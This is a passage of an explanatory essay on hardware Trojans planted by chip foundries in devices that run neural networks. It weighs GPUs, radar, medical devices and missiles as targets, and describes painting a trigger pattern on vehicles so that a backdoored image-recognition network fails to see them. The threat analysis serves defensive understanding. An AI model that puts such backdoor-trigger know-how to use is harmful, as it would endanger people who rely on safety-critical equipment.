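*HAMLOCK* excludes GPUs because they are not designed for the tight energy limits of small devices, so its results are not evidence that the attack would work on GPUs.

A government that didn't know which models the GPUs would run would probably gain more from stealing data or shutting the GPUs down, neither of which requires the weights, than from trying to cause one wrong answer. The operator could move the work to other GPUs if only some were faulty, but might have nowhere to move it if the foundry had altered every GPU of that type.

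GPUs are also used in more sensitive equipment, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar tracking systems and self-driving cars, according to NVIDIA. A foundry usually can't tell which of its GPUs will end up in a radar system. To attack one, it would have to alter many chips that end up elsewhere, and each of those gives someone another chance to find the Trojan.

*A weapon or medical device*

The strongest motive for tampering is to sabotage weapons. An enemy could paint the trigger pattern on its own vehicles so that a missile's image-recognition network fails to recognize them. Missiles may spend years in storage, so the attacker can wait, and replacing the chips in a whole stockpile would be slow. But armed forces also have the strongest reasons to inspect their chips, and they can order some from accredited foundries.

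Medical devices also stay in use for years, and a manufacturer may need regulatory approval before changing one. But the motive for tampering with them is weaker. A tampered device would have to misdiagnose many patients to raise a drug's sales noticeably, as in Clements and Lao's example, and errors that common are much easier to detect than a single rare one. An attacker who wants to harm one patient could change the medical record instead.

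A weapon whose chip has hard-wired weights is the most attractive of these targets, because the foundry knows the network and the owner cannot replace it quickly.
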